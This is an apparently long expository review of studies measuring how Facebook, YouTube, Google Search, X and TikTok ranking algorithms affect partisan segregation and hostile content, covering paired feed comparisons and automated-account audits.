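An invented example shows how both results can be true. A site publishes two articles. Ninety liberals and ten conservatives see the first, and ten liberals and ninety conservatives see the second. At the domain level, the site's audience is evenly split, so $S = 0$. At the link level, the average conservative sees an article with an 82% conservative audience and the average liberal sees one with an 18% conservative audience, so $S = 0.64$.

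If two partisan sites with the same 90–10 and 10–90 splits are added, and the mixed site gets half of all views, the index is 0.32 by domain and 0.64 by link. If the ranker then cuts the mixed site to a quarter of views, perhaps because its pages load slowly, the domain index rises to 0.48 while the link index stays at 0.64. The articles people see are as segregated as before, but the domain index would suggest that ranking had increased segregation by half.

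Messing suspects that something similar happened with links to YouTube, Reddit and other mixed sites. In a letter to *Science*, published with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he argues that the link-level result is the right one. In the reply, González-Bailón and Lazer point out that the overall result hides opposite effects. After ranking, segregation was higher for links shared by users and pages and much lower for links shared in groups. The cluster of news with a uniformly conservative audience also grew by either measure.

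Messing's argument about the average is stronger, because people read articles, not domains, and according to the original paper, dom
-level data understate segregation. But the reply is correct that an average of zero doesn't mean ranking had no effect. The small increase for links shared by users is consistent with the 2015 result, which covered only links from friends.

Both studies inferred a link's politics from its audience, so the same news agency story could count as liberal on one site and conservative on another. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by scoring the text of each article in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles rated by experts and applied it to about a million articles from 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. The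 gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats clicked on Facebook was 53% larger when measured by article than when every article was assigned its outlet's average slant.

Most of that gap existed before anyone clicked, since it was already 83% as large among articles that merely appeared in feeds. The 2015 figures give a similar answer when added up the same way, although that paper's conclusion seems to be the opposite. Cross-cutting news fell from between 40% and 45% among random users to 24.9% among clicks, and roughly four fifths of that fall came before the click. The papers differ mainly because Bakshy and colleagues compared clicks with ranking alone, while the 2026 figure for exposure combines ranking with friends, pages and groups.

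Braghieri and colleagues also estimated that a feed containing only what friends share would produce at least 60% of the gap in exposure, leaving at most 40% for ranking, pages and groups together. This bound is rough because they took their friendship figures from the 2015 study and did not account for any effect of clicks on later feeds.

In their browsing data from 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans, the slant gap between the parties was about the same for visits that began on social media (0.52 points on a five-point scale) as for visits that began on a news outlet's own homepage (0.50). In visits that began on a homepage, Democrats and Republicans chose different outlets but read articles of similar slant within each outlet (a gap of 0.01). In visits from social media, they also read articles of different slant within the same outlet (0.12, significant only at the 10% level).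 Different people may prefer different routes to the news, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking, but it shows that a large partisan gap can arise without a social media feed.

### Routes to YouTube videos and search results

YouTube hasn't given researchers comparable logs, so they have recorded volunteers' browsing instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a commercial panel of 309,813 Americans who watched 21 million videos on desktop computers from 2016 to 2019. They looked for three signs that recommendations led people to far-right channels.

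In one study of browsing records, people who mostly watched far-right YouTube channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, so far-right viewing wasn't peculiar to YouTube. People came to 41% of far-right videos directly from an outside website and to 36% from another YouTube video. For videos from mainstream left channels, 40% followed another video, so recommendations don't seem to have played a special role for the far right. Far-right videos were also no more common late in a viewing session than early in it.

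Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted arrivals from YouTube's homepage (8% for far-right videos) separately from arrivals from another video. The homepage also displays recommendations, and if it is included, recommendations could explain 44% of arrivals at far-right videos. The session test is also limited, because 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. It could detect someone moving from centrist to extreme videos in one evening, but not over six months. The panel recorded only what people watched, not which recommendations they turned down.

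Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) filled that last gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. In the second half of 2020, a browser extension installed by their 1,181 participants saved each YouTube page they visited, including the recommendations beside the video (about 18 on average). The researchers also compiled lists of 322 "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and 290 extremist ones.

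A small group of participants accounted for most of the time spent watching these channels. They had high levels of racial and gender resentment, measured in earlier surveys (in 2018 for most of the sample), and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through outside links. Among participants who did not subscribe to any of these channels, only 3% watched one of their videos after a recommendation. However, 3% of YouTube's American audience would be millions of people, and Chen and colleagues describe their estimate of such "rabbit holes" as a lower bound.

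In 2019, after most of the first study's data were collected and before any of the second's were, YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline content. The 2020 result might reflect that change. The earlier panel is some evidence against this, since it also found little sign of a pull to the far right before the change, but its data didn't show recommendations directly. Researchers have since used bots that imitate real YouTube users to make the comparison these studies lacked.

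Google Search users choose a query before Google ranks the results. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the results Google showed participants with the news they visited, in 2018 and again in 2020. Partisan differences in the results were small and inconsistent, and participants' queries and demographics partly explained them. Partisan differences in the news participants visited were more consistent. Strong Republicans visited more right-leaning news than independents did in both years, and strong Democrats visited more left-leaning news.

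Two other datasets give similar results. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that news sites' visitors from Google were more politically mixed than their visitors from other routes. Braghieri and colleagues found a slant gap of 0.10 in visits that began with a search engine, a fifth of the gap for social media. So Google's ranking doesn't appear to have separated partisans much. These results are weak evidence about social media, where people open a feed without searching for anything in particular.

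### When a recommendation becomes a choice

All of these studies treat a friend, a followed page or a subscription as the user's own choice, but platforms also recommend whom to follow. Suppose a user subscribes to ten partisan channels and found four of them through recommendations two years ago. A browsing study today would count the videos from all ten as chosen. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern when they note that susceptible viewers may have been radicalized before 2019. Their 3% figure measures new arrivals during the study, so it can't show how existing subscribers first found the channels.

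Clicks also influence ranking, because rankers learn from them. In an invented example, 30 of 100 news links in a feed come from the other side, and the user clicks on 10% of friendly links and 8% of opposing ones. If the ranker then allots space in proportion to clicks, the opposing share falls to 2.4 / (2.4 + 7.0), or about 26%. The log shows this loss of about four points at the ranking step, but the loss would disappear if the user clicked on both kinds of link at the same rate or if the ranker ignored clicks. Because the loss requires both causes, there is no correct way to attribute a percentage of it to each.

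Studying changes over time can partly address this problem. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked US engagement with 1,231 news domains from 2017 to 2020. The ideological gap between what liberals and conservatives consumed widened in two distinct shifts, which the researchers link to two major News Feed updates. The timing suggests that preferences alone did not drive the gap. But political news was also changing, the study had no unaffected comparison group, and it measured engagement by domain, which has the problems described above.

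Recommendations do not always make networks more partisan. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, describe an earlier test in which bots built networks on Twitter. The bots that ignored the "Who to Follow" suggestions ended up in more politically uniform networks than those that used them. But a randomized experiment on X has since found that the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. Whether recommendations make networks more or less partisan may well depend on the platform and the year.

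These figures are also getting old. The 2026 Facebook paper uses data from 2019, and the Twitter data in Efstratiou and colleagues date from February 2023. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 Facebook has added posts that its algorithm selects even though no friend or page shared them with the user. The three steps of 2015 don't account for these posts. Where these posts fill much of the feed, the finding that friends matter more than ranking applies to an earlier version of Facebook.

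The Twitter data also show that a feed can be less segregated without being less partisan. Efstratiou and colleagues compared the chronological and ranked feeds of 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a political side in the chronological feed (a correlation of 0.15) than in the ranked one (0.06), which suggests that users' own choices of whom to follow sorted them more than the ranking did. The correlation may be lower in the ranked feed partly because it showed more people the same few accounts, which reduces segregation but increases partisan exposure when those accounts are partisan. Elon Musk's account, which the researchers classed as right-leaning, appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones.

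## Comparing ranked and chronological feeds for the same users

Platform logs don't include the feed that the same people would have seen without ranking. Researchers can get that feed on X because every user has both a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Several teams have collected both feeds together.

### The paired design

Each participant installs a browser extension that copies the top of the ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collect the chronological feed for the same account. Because both feeds belong to the same person, a difference between them can't be explained by the person's age, politics or the accounts they follow.

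Let $R_u$ be the share of partisan posts (or any other average) in user $u$'s ranked feed, and $C_u$ the share in the same user's chronological feed. For $n$ users, the estimated effect of ranking is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\left(R_u - C_u\right)$$

Suppose a user named Anna follows politics and has 60 partisan posts per 100 in her chronological feed and 65 in her ranked one. Another user, Ben, follows football and has 2 in his chronological feed and 3 in his ranked one. The paired estimate of ranking's effect is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 extra partisan posts per 100. If researchers saw only the feed each user normally uses, selection bias could outweigh this effect. For example, if Anna normally used the chronological feed and Ben the ranked one, ranking would appear to remove 57 partisan posts per 100.

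A paired comparison is about as good as an experiment for measuring what ranking did to a given person's feed on a given day. Experimenters randomize because they can normally see only one of the two outcomes for each person, and here they see both. Some researchers still call such studies observational because nobody assigns the participants to anything. Ziv Epstein used the word for his own study of X in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), and Efstratiou and colleagues call their work a description rather than a strict causal assessment.

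The caution makes more sense for other questions. The ranking algorithm has learned from each user's past behavior, so the difference between the feeds reflects both the platform's design and the user's own habits. Participants also don't use one feed for a month and then the other, so the comparison can't show how either feed affects their attitudes over time.

### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues published the best-known paired study in 2025, using data from February 2023. They recruited 806 US Twitter users through a paid survey site. A browser extension copied each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that they wouldn't see the tweets early. Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed, shuffled together. On average, 2.35 of the ten appeared in both feeds. People could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

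These are the main results:

| Average per tweet | Chronological | Ranked | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.151 | 0.202 | +0.24 SD |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 SD |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 SD |
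| Reader's feeling about the other side (−2 to +2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feeling about their own side (−2 to +2) | 0.060 | 0.074 | +0.08 SD |

(Tweets that the reader did not consider political count as zero in the political rows.)

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 26 outcomes. The significant results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. One hypothesis was that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and calmer, since platforms choose rankings that bring people back. It failed because readers reported slightly more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

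The increase in hostility is three extra hostile tweets per hundred, or 36% amplification by the formula given earlier. The figure in SD units is easy to misread because Milli and colleagues divided by the SD of users' averages over about ten tweets, which is roughly 0.13 for hostility. Single tweets vary more than averages. Their SD would be about 0.28, which would make the same increase only 0.11 SD. The change in feeling about the other side is also small per tweet, at one extra step down the five-step scale for about every 27 tweets.

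Ranking hardly changed how many of the tweets were political, but it changed which political tweets appeared. The share of political tweets expressing hostility rose from 37% in the chronological feed to 44% in the ranked feed, and the share expressing any anger rose from 52% to 62%. The share that readers placed in the political center fell from 41% to 34%. The far-right share nearly doubled, from 3.9% to 7.4%, and the far-left share rose from 8.5% to 10.6%.

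The GPT-4 labels gave effects of 0.19 SD for partisanship, 0.25 for hostility and 0.55 for anger, all close to the readers' figures. For anger in political tweets alone, GPT-4's labels gave about twice the effect that readers' labels did (1.47 SD against 0.75), so the size of that result depends heavily on whether readers or GPT-4 label the tweets.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi compared the two feeds in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) and found more emotional content in the ranked one, as Milli and colleagues did at about the same time. This is better evidence about ranking than the word-count studies provide.

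Users see less anger when they turn ranking off partly because news outlets tweet many plain headlines throughout the day, and these take up much of the chronological feed. Reuters supplied 532 of the chronological tweets and 14 of the ranked ones, and the New York Times supplied 529 and 135. The median chronological tweet was an hour and a half old and had 39 likes, while the median ranked tweet was 15 hours old and had 744.

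The study period was also unusual. Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, about 8% of all ranked tweets. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets. Musk denied it. His extra tweets could explain part of the increase in hostility, but about half of them would have to be hostile to explain all of it, which seems unlikely.

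### Stated and revealed preferences

The ranked feed may show people angrier tweets because they like them. Twitter's own randomized tests found that users spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Economists would call this a revealed preference, one inferred from behavior. Milli and colleagues measured stated preferences, or what people say they want, by asking participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown on Twitter.

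Participants wanted 65% of all ranked tweets and 63% of all chronological ones, a small difference (+0.06 SD). For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse than the chronological one (−0.18 SD). Participants did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. They wanted 56% of those in the ranked feed, still more than half, compared with 60% in the chronological feed.

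The researchers then rebuilt each user's feed from the answers. They scored a tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", took the ten highest, and broke ties at random. In a second version, they broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility:

| Average per tweet | Ranked | Rebuilt, random ties | Rebuilt, ties against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
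| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.119 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.545 | 0.402 | 0.338 |
| Wanted by the reader (−1 to +1) | 0.526 | 0.892 | 0.896 |

When ties were broken at random, the rebuilt feed was less hostile than the ranked one, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about either side also did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that ranked by this question might therefore show its users fewer insults against their own side, but also less disagreement.

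On Twitter, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% in both. Someone who wants people to see more of the other side's views could count the increase for left-leaning users as a benefit of ranking, though the extra tweets were presumably not the most persuasive ones.

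The second rebuilt feed cut hostility by more than half, and the researchers report that it avoided the extra exposure to agreeable content. It didn't reduce how much readers wanted the tweets, but the method almost guarantees this, because reordering tied tweets can't change their scores. Ties were also very common. The two feeds together gave each user only 17 or 18 different tweets, and users typically said "yes" to about 11 of them. For a typical user, wanted tweets could fill all ten places, and the rule for ties decided which ones were included.

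The exercise shows that a less hostile feed could leave users just as satisfied, by their own account. It doesn't show what would happen if a platform applied the same rule to thousands of candidate posts. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. About half of this pool came from the engagement-based ranker.

### Which accounts gained

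In a December 2025 paper, Efstratiou and colleagues compared the feeds of 376 people from this study, looking at accounts instead of tweets. Because the original sample leaned left, they matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one. They classified an account as left or right by which participants followed it, then counted how many of the 376 people saw it in each feed.

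Right-leaning accounts gained from ranking in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Musk's account gained the most, followed by provocative accounts such as Hodgetwins (seen by 39 more people) and Ian Miles Cheong's @stillgray (37 more). The Onion was seen by 43 fewer people and the Associated Press by 40 fewer.

To find out why, the researchers used a regression on 2,667 accounts to model the change in each account's number of viewers. A language model had labeled each tweet as political or not, and as "agitating" if it stirred up conflict. Accounts gained viewers if more of their tweets were agitating and lost viewers if more were political. These results fit the finding that ranking did not change the amount of political content but made it angrier.

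An account's gain in viewers depended most on whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it since buying Twitter. An account he had interacted with gained 1.5 more viewers out of 376 than an otherwise similar one. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected by chance, and with 28 of the left-leaning accounts, about half the 55 expected.

With these controls, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones ($p = 0.92$). The researchers conclude that the gains came from behavior the algorithm rewarded and from Musk's attention, and probably not from politics as such. This is plausible, but left-leaning accounts still lost viewers relative to neutral ones after the same controls ($p < 0.001$), and the model doesn't explain why.

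Musk's attention to certain accounts might also be a result of their visibility rather than its cause, since the ranker may have shown them to him more often, giving him more chances to reply. The "agitating" label is also rough and agreed only moderately with one researcher's reading of 200 tweets (an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 is perfect).

In early 2023, users saw more right-wing content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The ranker may have favored right-wing accounts, or it may have favored quarrels that right-wing accounts were more likely to start. Users' exposure was the same either way, but the cause matters for fixing the problem, because removing a political bias from the code would help only if the code contained one.

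### Personal values on X in 2024

The newest paired study measures conflict with users' values rather than partisanship. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a 2026 brief report in *PNAS* by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, covers 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024, sampled with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19, such as tradition, security and care for nature. An AI model then labeled the values expressed in the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds.

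People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the values that the ranking algorithm amplified correlated negatively with those the user had reported (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). Overall, the algorithm promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

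The pattern held for both parties but was stronger for Democrats. In an essay reprinted by Stuff, the researchers put the misalignment of amplified content at more than four times as great for Democrats as for Republicans. (A ratio like that can come from two small numbers, so it doesn't by itself mean that Democrats' feeds were full of posts they disliked.)

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. They tracked participants' activity for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. Participants liked and reposted posts that generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and the posts Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average. If people reply to argue and the ranker treats a reply as a sign of strong interest, it will show them more posts that they want to argue with.

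Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the weights can make up for that. Suppose all of the other interactions were likes, and take the 2023 weights. Replies then contribute 0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92 to the score and likes 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47, so the rarest reaction supplies two thirds of the total. At the August 2026 reply weight, it supplies about 42%. (Nobody outside X knows the weights in use when the researchers collected the feeds.)

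Most engagement consists of likes, which users gave to posts they agreed with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Adding posts from strangers could also explain part of the finding. For example, a user who cares about nature and not about tradition might follow accounts that write 10 posts per 100 on nature and 2 on tradition, while the platform as a whole has 4 and 6. If ranking fills half of the feed with average posts from strangers, the feed has 7 posts per 100 on nature and 4 on tradition. Ranking has then reduced posts on the value the user holds and increased posts on the one the user doesn't. This gives a negative correlation, even though replies played no part and the feed still matches the user fairly well.

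Adding posts from strangers could also produce the party difference. Petrova reports that the posts with the most engagement across the platform aligned more closely with Republican values. If posts from strangers lean that way, adding them will move a Democrat's feed further from the user's own views than a Republican's. The 2023 data fit this explanation, since ranking doubled the share of opposing content for left-leaning users and left it unchanged for right-leaning ones. 404 Media quotes Epstein as saying that there may simply be more right-wing content on X. Comparing only posts from followed accounts in both feeds would help separate the effect of dilution from that of replies.

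X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, did support the reply explanation in a post on the platform on August 18, 2026. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces the post, in which Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait and that X had known this. Bier added that "this is no longer true" because in July X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

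Bier gave no data for the reduction. On the reading described earlier, the published weight for posts by mutual follows rose from 5 to 20, an increase of 15 but only a factor of four. Either change would push strangers' posts down relative to friends' posts, so some reduction is likely. Nobody has yet published a paired study from after the change, and Engadget's writer reported seeing no improvement.

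The same ranker looks less opposed to users' values in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which sorted posts by the values that participants chose and found no correlation between the new order and X's own. A ranker that worked against those values would have produced a negative correlation. The two results measure different things, because the 2025 study started from a feed that X had already selected, and conflicting posts could have entered at that stage. Still, they suggest that X's ranking fails to account for users' values more than it works against them.

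### Limits of a single snapshot

Paired studies usually cover only the top of the feed. Milli and colleagues asked users about the first ten tweets in each feed, while Bouchaud's team found that people viewed an average of 30 per session. In Milli and colleagues' study, position within the first ten made no significant difference, and the results held when they used only the first five. This suggests that tweets 11 to 30 would give similar results, but it isn't conclusive.

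The extensions run in a desktop browser, and many people use X mainly on a phone. In the 2023 study, 18% of those who consented did not complete the data collection because they declined to use the extension or it failed. The sample was 77% left-leaning, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The share of political tweets that were hostile rose less for right-leaning users (from 45% to 48%) than for left-leaning users (from 34% to 43%), so the effect might be smaller in a more balanced sample. Quotas, which Epstein and colleagues used, can correct the mix of parties but not a general reluctance to install tracking software.

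Ratings of individual tweets are also weak evidence of lasting attitudes. A participant who has just answered a dozen questions about an insulting tweet has paid it more attention than most people scrolling past would. Participants also report how that tweet makes them feel about the other side, whereas affective polarization is a lasting dislike of the other side. The feeling could fade within minutes or accumulate over thousands of tweets, and researchers can't tell which from a single session.

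Another difficulty is that the ranked feed already reflects the user's past behavior. If someone has spent three years replying angrily to politicians, the ranker will show them more posts from politicians, and the difference between that person's ranked and chronological feeds will include the effect of those three years. Automated accounts avoid this because researchers control their whole history. X has also shown such accounts extra right-leaning content, but using a made-up history creates other problems.

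Ranking also affects the chronological feed. The randomized experiment on X mentioned earlier, which also collected paired feeds, confirmed that people follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed. People who post may also have learned to write the kind of post that the ranker promotes, and those posts then appear in both feeds. Suppose that without these effects the chronological feeds of 2023 would have contained 6 hostile tweets per 100 instead of 8.5. The total effect of ranking would then be 5.6 extra hostile tweets per 100, but the paired comparison would detect only 3.1 of them.

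## Audits with automated accounts

Audits with automated accounts, often called sock puppets or bots, let researchers choose the past behavior that shapes a feed. Researchers create new accounts, assign each one a trait such as a political leaning, and train it by having it follow certain accounts or watch certain videos. Then they let the accounts browse and compare what the platform shows each one.

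Automated accounts let researchers control for user choice. If one bot has watched Democratic videos and another Republican videos, and both then scroll in exactly the same way, a consistent difference between their feeds can't come from how they scroll. But bots don't reproduce real behavior or the real mix of users. Someone who follows four politicians probably also follows a football club and relatives, whereas a bot that follows only politicians and news outlets gives the platform no sign of other interests. Results averaged over 30 left-wing and 30 right-wing bots also don't represent the average for the platform's users.

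### Accounts that only follow

The simplest bots follow other accounts and never react to a post. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran 20 of them on Twitter around the US midterm elections of November 2022 for *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. They analyzed 18, because Twitter restricted the other two. Each bot started by following one Senate candidate and then added about a dozen accounts a day. Half of the bots chose from accounts retweeted by those they already followed, and half followed accounts that Twitter suggested. By November, five bots had left-leaning networks, five had right-leaning ones and eight had a mixture.

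Twice a day the researchers copied the first 50 tweets from each bot's ranked and chronological feeds. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (mostly retweets left-leaning influencers) to +1 (mostly retweets right-leaning ones). The ranked feed moved the average score 0.12 points to the right. Compared with a left-leaning network, a mixed network moved it 0.69 points to the right and a right-leaning network moved it 1.54 points.

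So the follow network mattered up to 13 times as much as the recommender, but that ratio depends on how partisan the networks were. If the bots had ended up in mildly left and mildly right networks, the same 0.12 would have looked larger by comparison.

For left-leaning bots, the shift may have occurred without any extra right-leaning tweets. The ranked feed cut election content from 30.5% to 24.9% of what they saw, and tweets by nonpolitical authors, who score 0, pull a negative average toward 0. This can't explain the result for right-leaning bots, whose ranked feeds were further right than their chronological ones. Right-leaning bots also saw at least one false or unsupported election rumor in 28% of ranked sessions, compared with 14% of chronological ones.

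Whether links to unreliable websites rose or fell also depends on the denominator. For left-leaning bots, such links fell from 0.7% of tweets in the chronological feed to 0.1% in the ranked feed. As a share of all links, they rose from 3.8% to 9.0%, because the ranked feed contained few links of any kind.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 bots on X from October 2 to November 19, 2024. They studied posts from strangers, which made up 56% to 62% of the For You feeds of bots that followed anyone. A chronological feed can't serve as the baseline for these posts because it doesn't contain them. The researchers instead compared 30 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning bots with 30 "balanced" ones, which followed moderate news outlets from both sides and both presidential candidates. For each author, they calculated

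$$a = \frac{E_{\text{partisan}} + 1}{E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1$$

where $E$ is the number of times the author appears per 1,000 tweets, with more weight for tweets near the top. The added 1s stop rare authors from producing enormous ratios, but they also shrink the results. An author who appears once per 1,000 tweets for balanced bots and three times for left-leaning ones gets +100%, whereas the ordinary formula gives +200%.

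Both left-leaning and right-leaning bots were shown more posts from authors who shared their assigned leaning and fewer from authors who didn't. The amplified authors' visibility rose by an average of 37% in the left-leaning bots' feeds and 30% in the right-leaning bots' feeds. Each partisan bot followed only 14 accounts, so X needed little information to start personalizing feeds by politics.

The remaining 30 bots followed nobody. Among the 100 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors received 31% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 21%. This suggests that a new user's default feed leaned right in those weeks, but these bots had no comparison feed. If right-leaning authors were posting more or attracting more engagement, a recommender that ignored politics could produce the same gap.

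### Accounts that react to posts

Bots that never react give the ranker little to learn from, since its main job is to predict reactions. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to supply the reactions. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. Each had one of 14 personas, which are fixed descriptions of a person's age, education, politics and so on, based on census and survey data. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. (The prompt nudged it to do something other than ignore at least once every five posts.)

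Every account browsed both feeds, which allows the same paired comparison as with real users. The researchers also fixed each account's politics before it opened X, which avoids a circularity. Researchers often infer real users' politics from the posts they like, but those likes depend partly on what the platform has shown them.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
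|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |

The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for all accounts. It did not amplify left-leaning posts even for left-leaning accounts, and it reduced them for right-leaning accounts. The average account saw about 3.5 more right-leaning posts and 1.5 more toxic posts per 100.

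As in the paired studies, adding posts from average strangers could explain why left-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts, since they presumably followed few people who write them. It doesn't explain the results for right-leaning accounts well, because average strangers should have diluted the right-leaning posts in their feeds and added some left-leaning ones, but the opposite happened. Unless strangers on X were even further right than the people these accounts followed, X must have been selecting posts that suited the right-leaning accounts.

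These results seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that left-leaning bots did see more left-leaning authors. The two studies covered the same platform in overlapping weeks but used different baselines. Suppose that 20% of the posts in a left-leaning bot's Following feed are left-leaning, as are 19% of its recommended posts from strangers. For a balanced bot, the share from strangers is 12%. The left-leaning bot's share from strangers is then 58% higher than the balanced bot's. But if strangers fill half of its For You feed and the other half matches its Following feed, 19.5% of the For You feed is left-leaning, slightly less than in the Following feed.

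GPT-4o may caricature the conservative or progressive it plays, which would affect what X learned about the account. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that such biases could change the amount of amplification. The best reason to take the pattern seriously is that Milli and colleagues found a similar difference between real left-leaning and right-leaning users in 2023.

The timing is a bigger worry, because the data begin on the day of an election that Donald Trump won, when right-leaning posts may have attracted unusual attention. X also influenced the baseline, because the agents chose whom to follow from its list of suggestions.

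The researchers also randomly varied the age, gender or location displayed on some accounts, while leaving the persona unchanged. No average effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. X may respond to these details differently for different users, but 20 accounts per group is too few to identify those users reliably.

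### Accounts that watch videos

On TikTok, a user's viewing history matters more than whom they follow, because recommendations supply nearly everything in the For You feed. The largest audit of TikTok is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*. Every week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen of the accounts were trained for a day by watching up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels that supported one party. The other three, all in Georgia, had no training. For the next six days, each account watched ten videos an hour from its For You feed, for up to ten seconds each.

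Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts as suspected bots, and some phones lost their connection. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an informal account of the project, the team describes losing weeks of Texas data because nobody was available to fix the phones. The researchers kept only matched pairs of Democratic and Republican accounts that had each seen at least 150 recommended videos. (They had planned to require 500.)

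The accounts received 284,093 recommended videos. Three language models classified the political content of the videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the total. The paper reports that Republican accounts received 11.5% more videos favoring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and that Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos favoring the other side.

These figures appear to be percentage points, because the relative gap is much larger. In this analysis, videos attacking Democrats made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while videos attacking Republicans made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party made up 2.9% and 2.3%, respectively. In total, Democratic accounts saw opposing videos about twice as often (17.1% against 8.1%), and attacks accounted for nearly all of the difference.

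(The paper also defines an overall skew as the average score of Republican accounts minus that of Democratic accounts. By that definition, a platform that simply showed each side its own party's videos would have a large "Republican skew". The comparisons above don't have this problem.)

Republican videos might simply have been more popular. To test this, the researchers built 48 simple models that draw videos at random, with each video's chance of selection proportional to a measure such as its likes, its comments or the channel's followers. Some versions favor recent videos. For each draw, the researchers subtracted the share of Democratic videos from the share of Republican ones. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe the models more fully in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, a preprint of the same study.

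TikTok's actual recommendations had a skew of about 0.2, where 0 is balanced and 1 is entirely Republican. All 48 models gave much lower values, and most leaned Democratic. Republican videos had more likes, comments, plays and shares, but their lead would need to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

The researchers also considered whether Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, but found no sign of this in the comments. Pro-Democratic comments made up 8.5% of comments on Republican videos, and pro-Republican comments made up 12.9% of comments on Democratic videos, a difference that was not significant.

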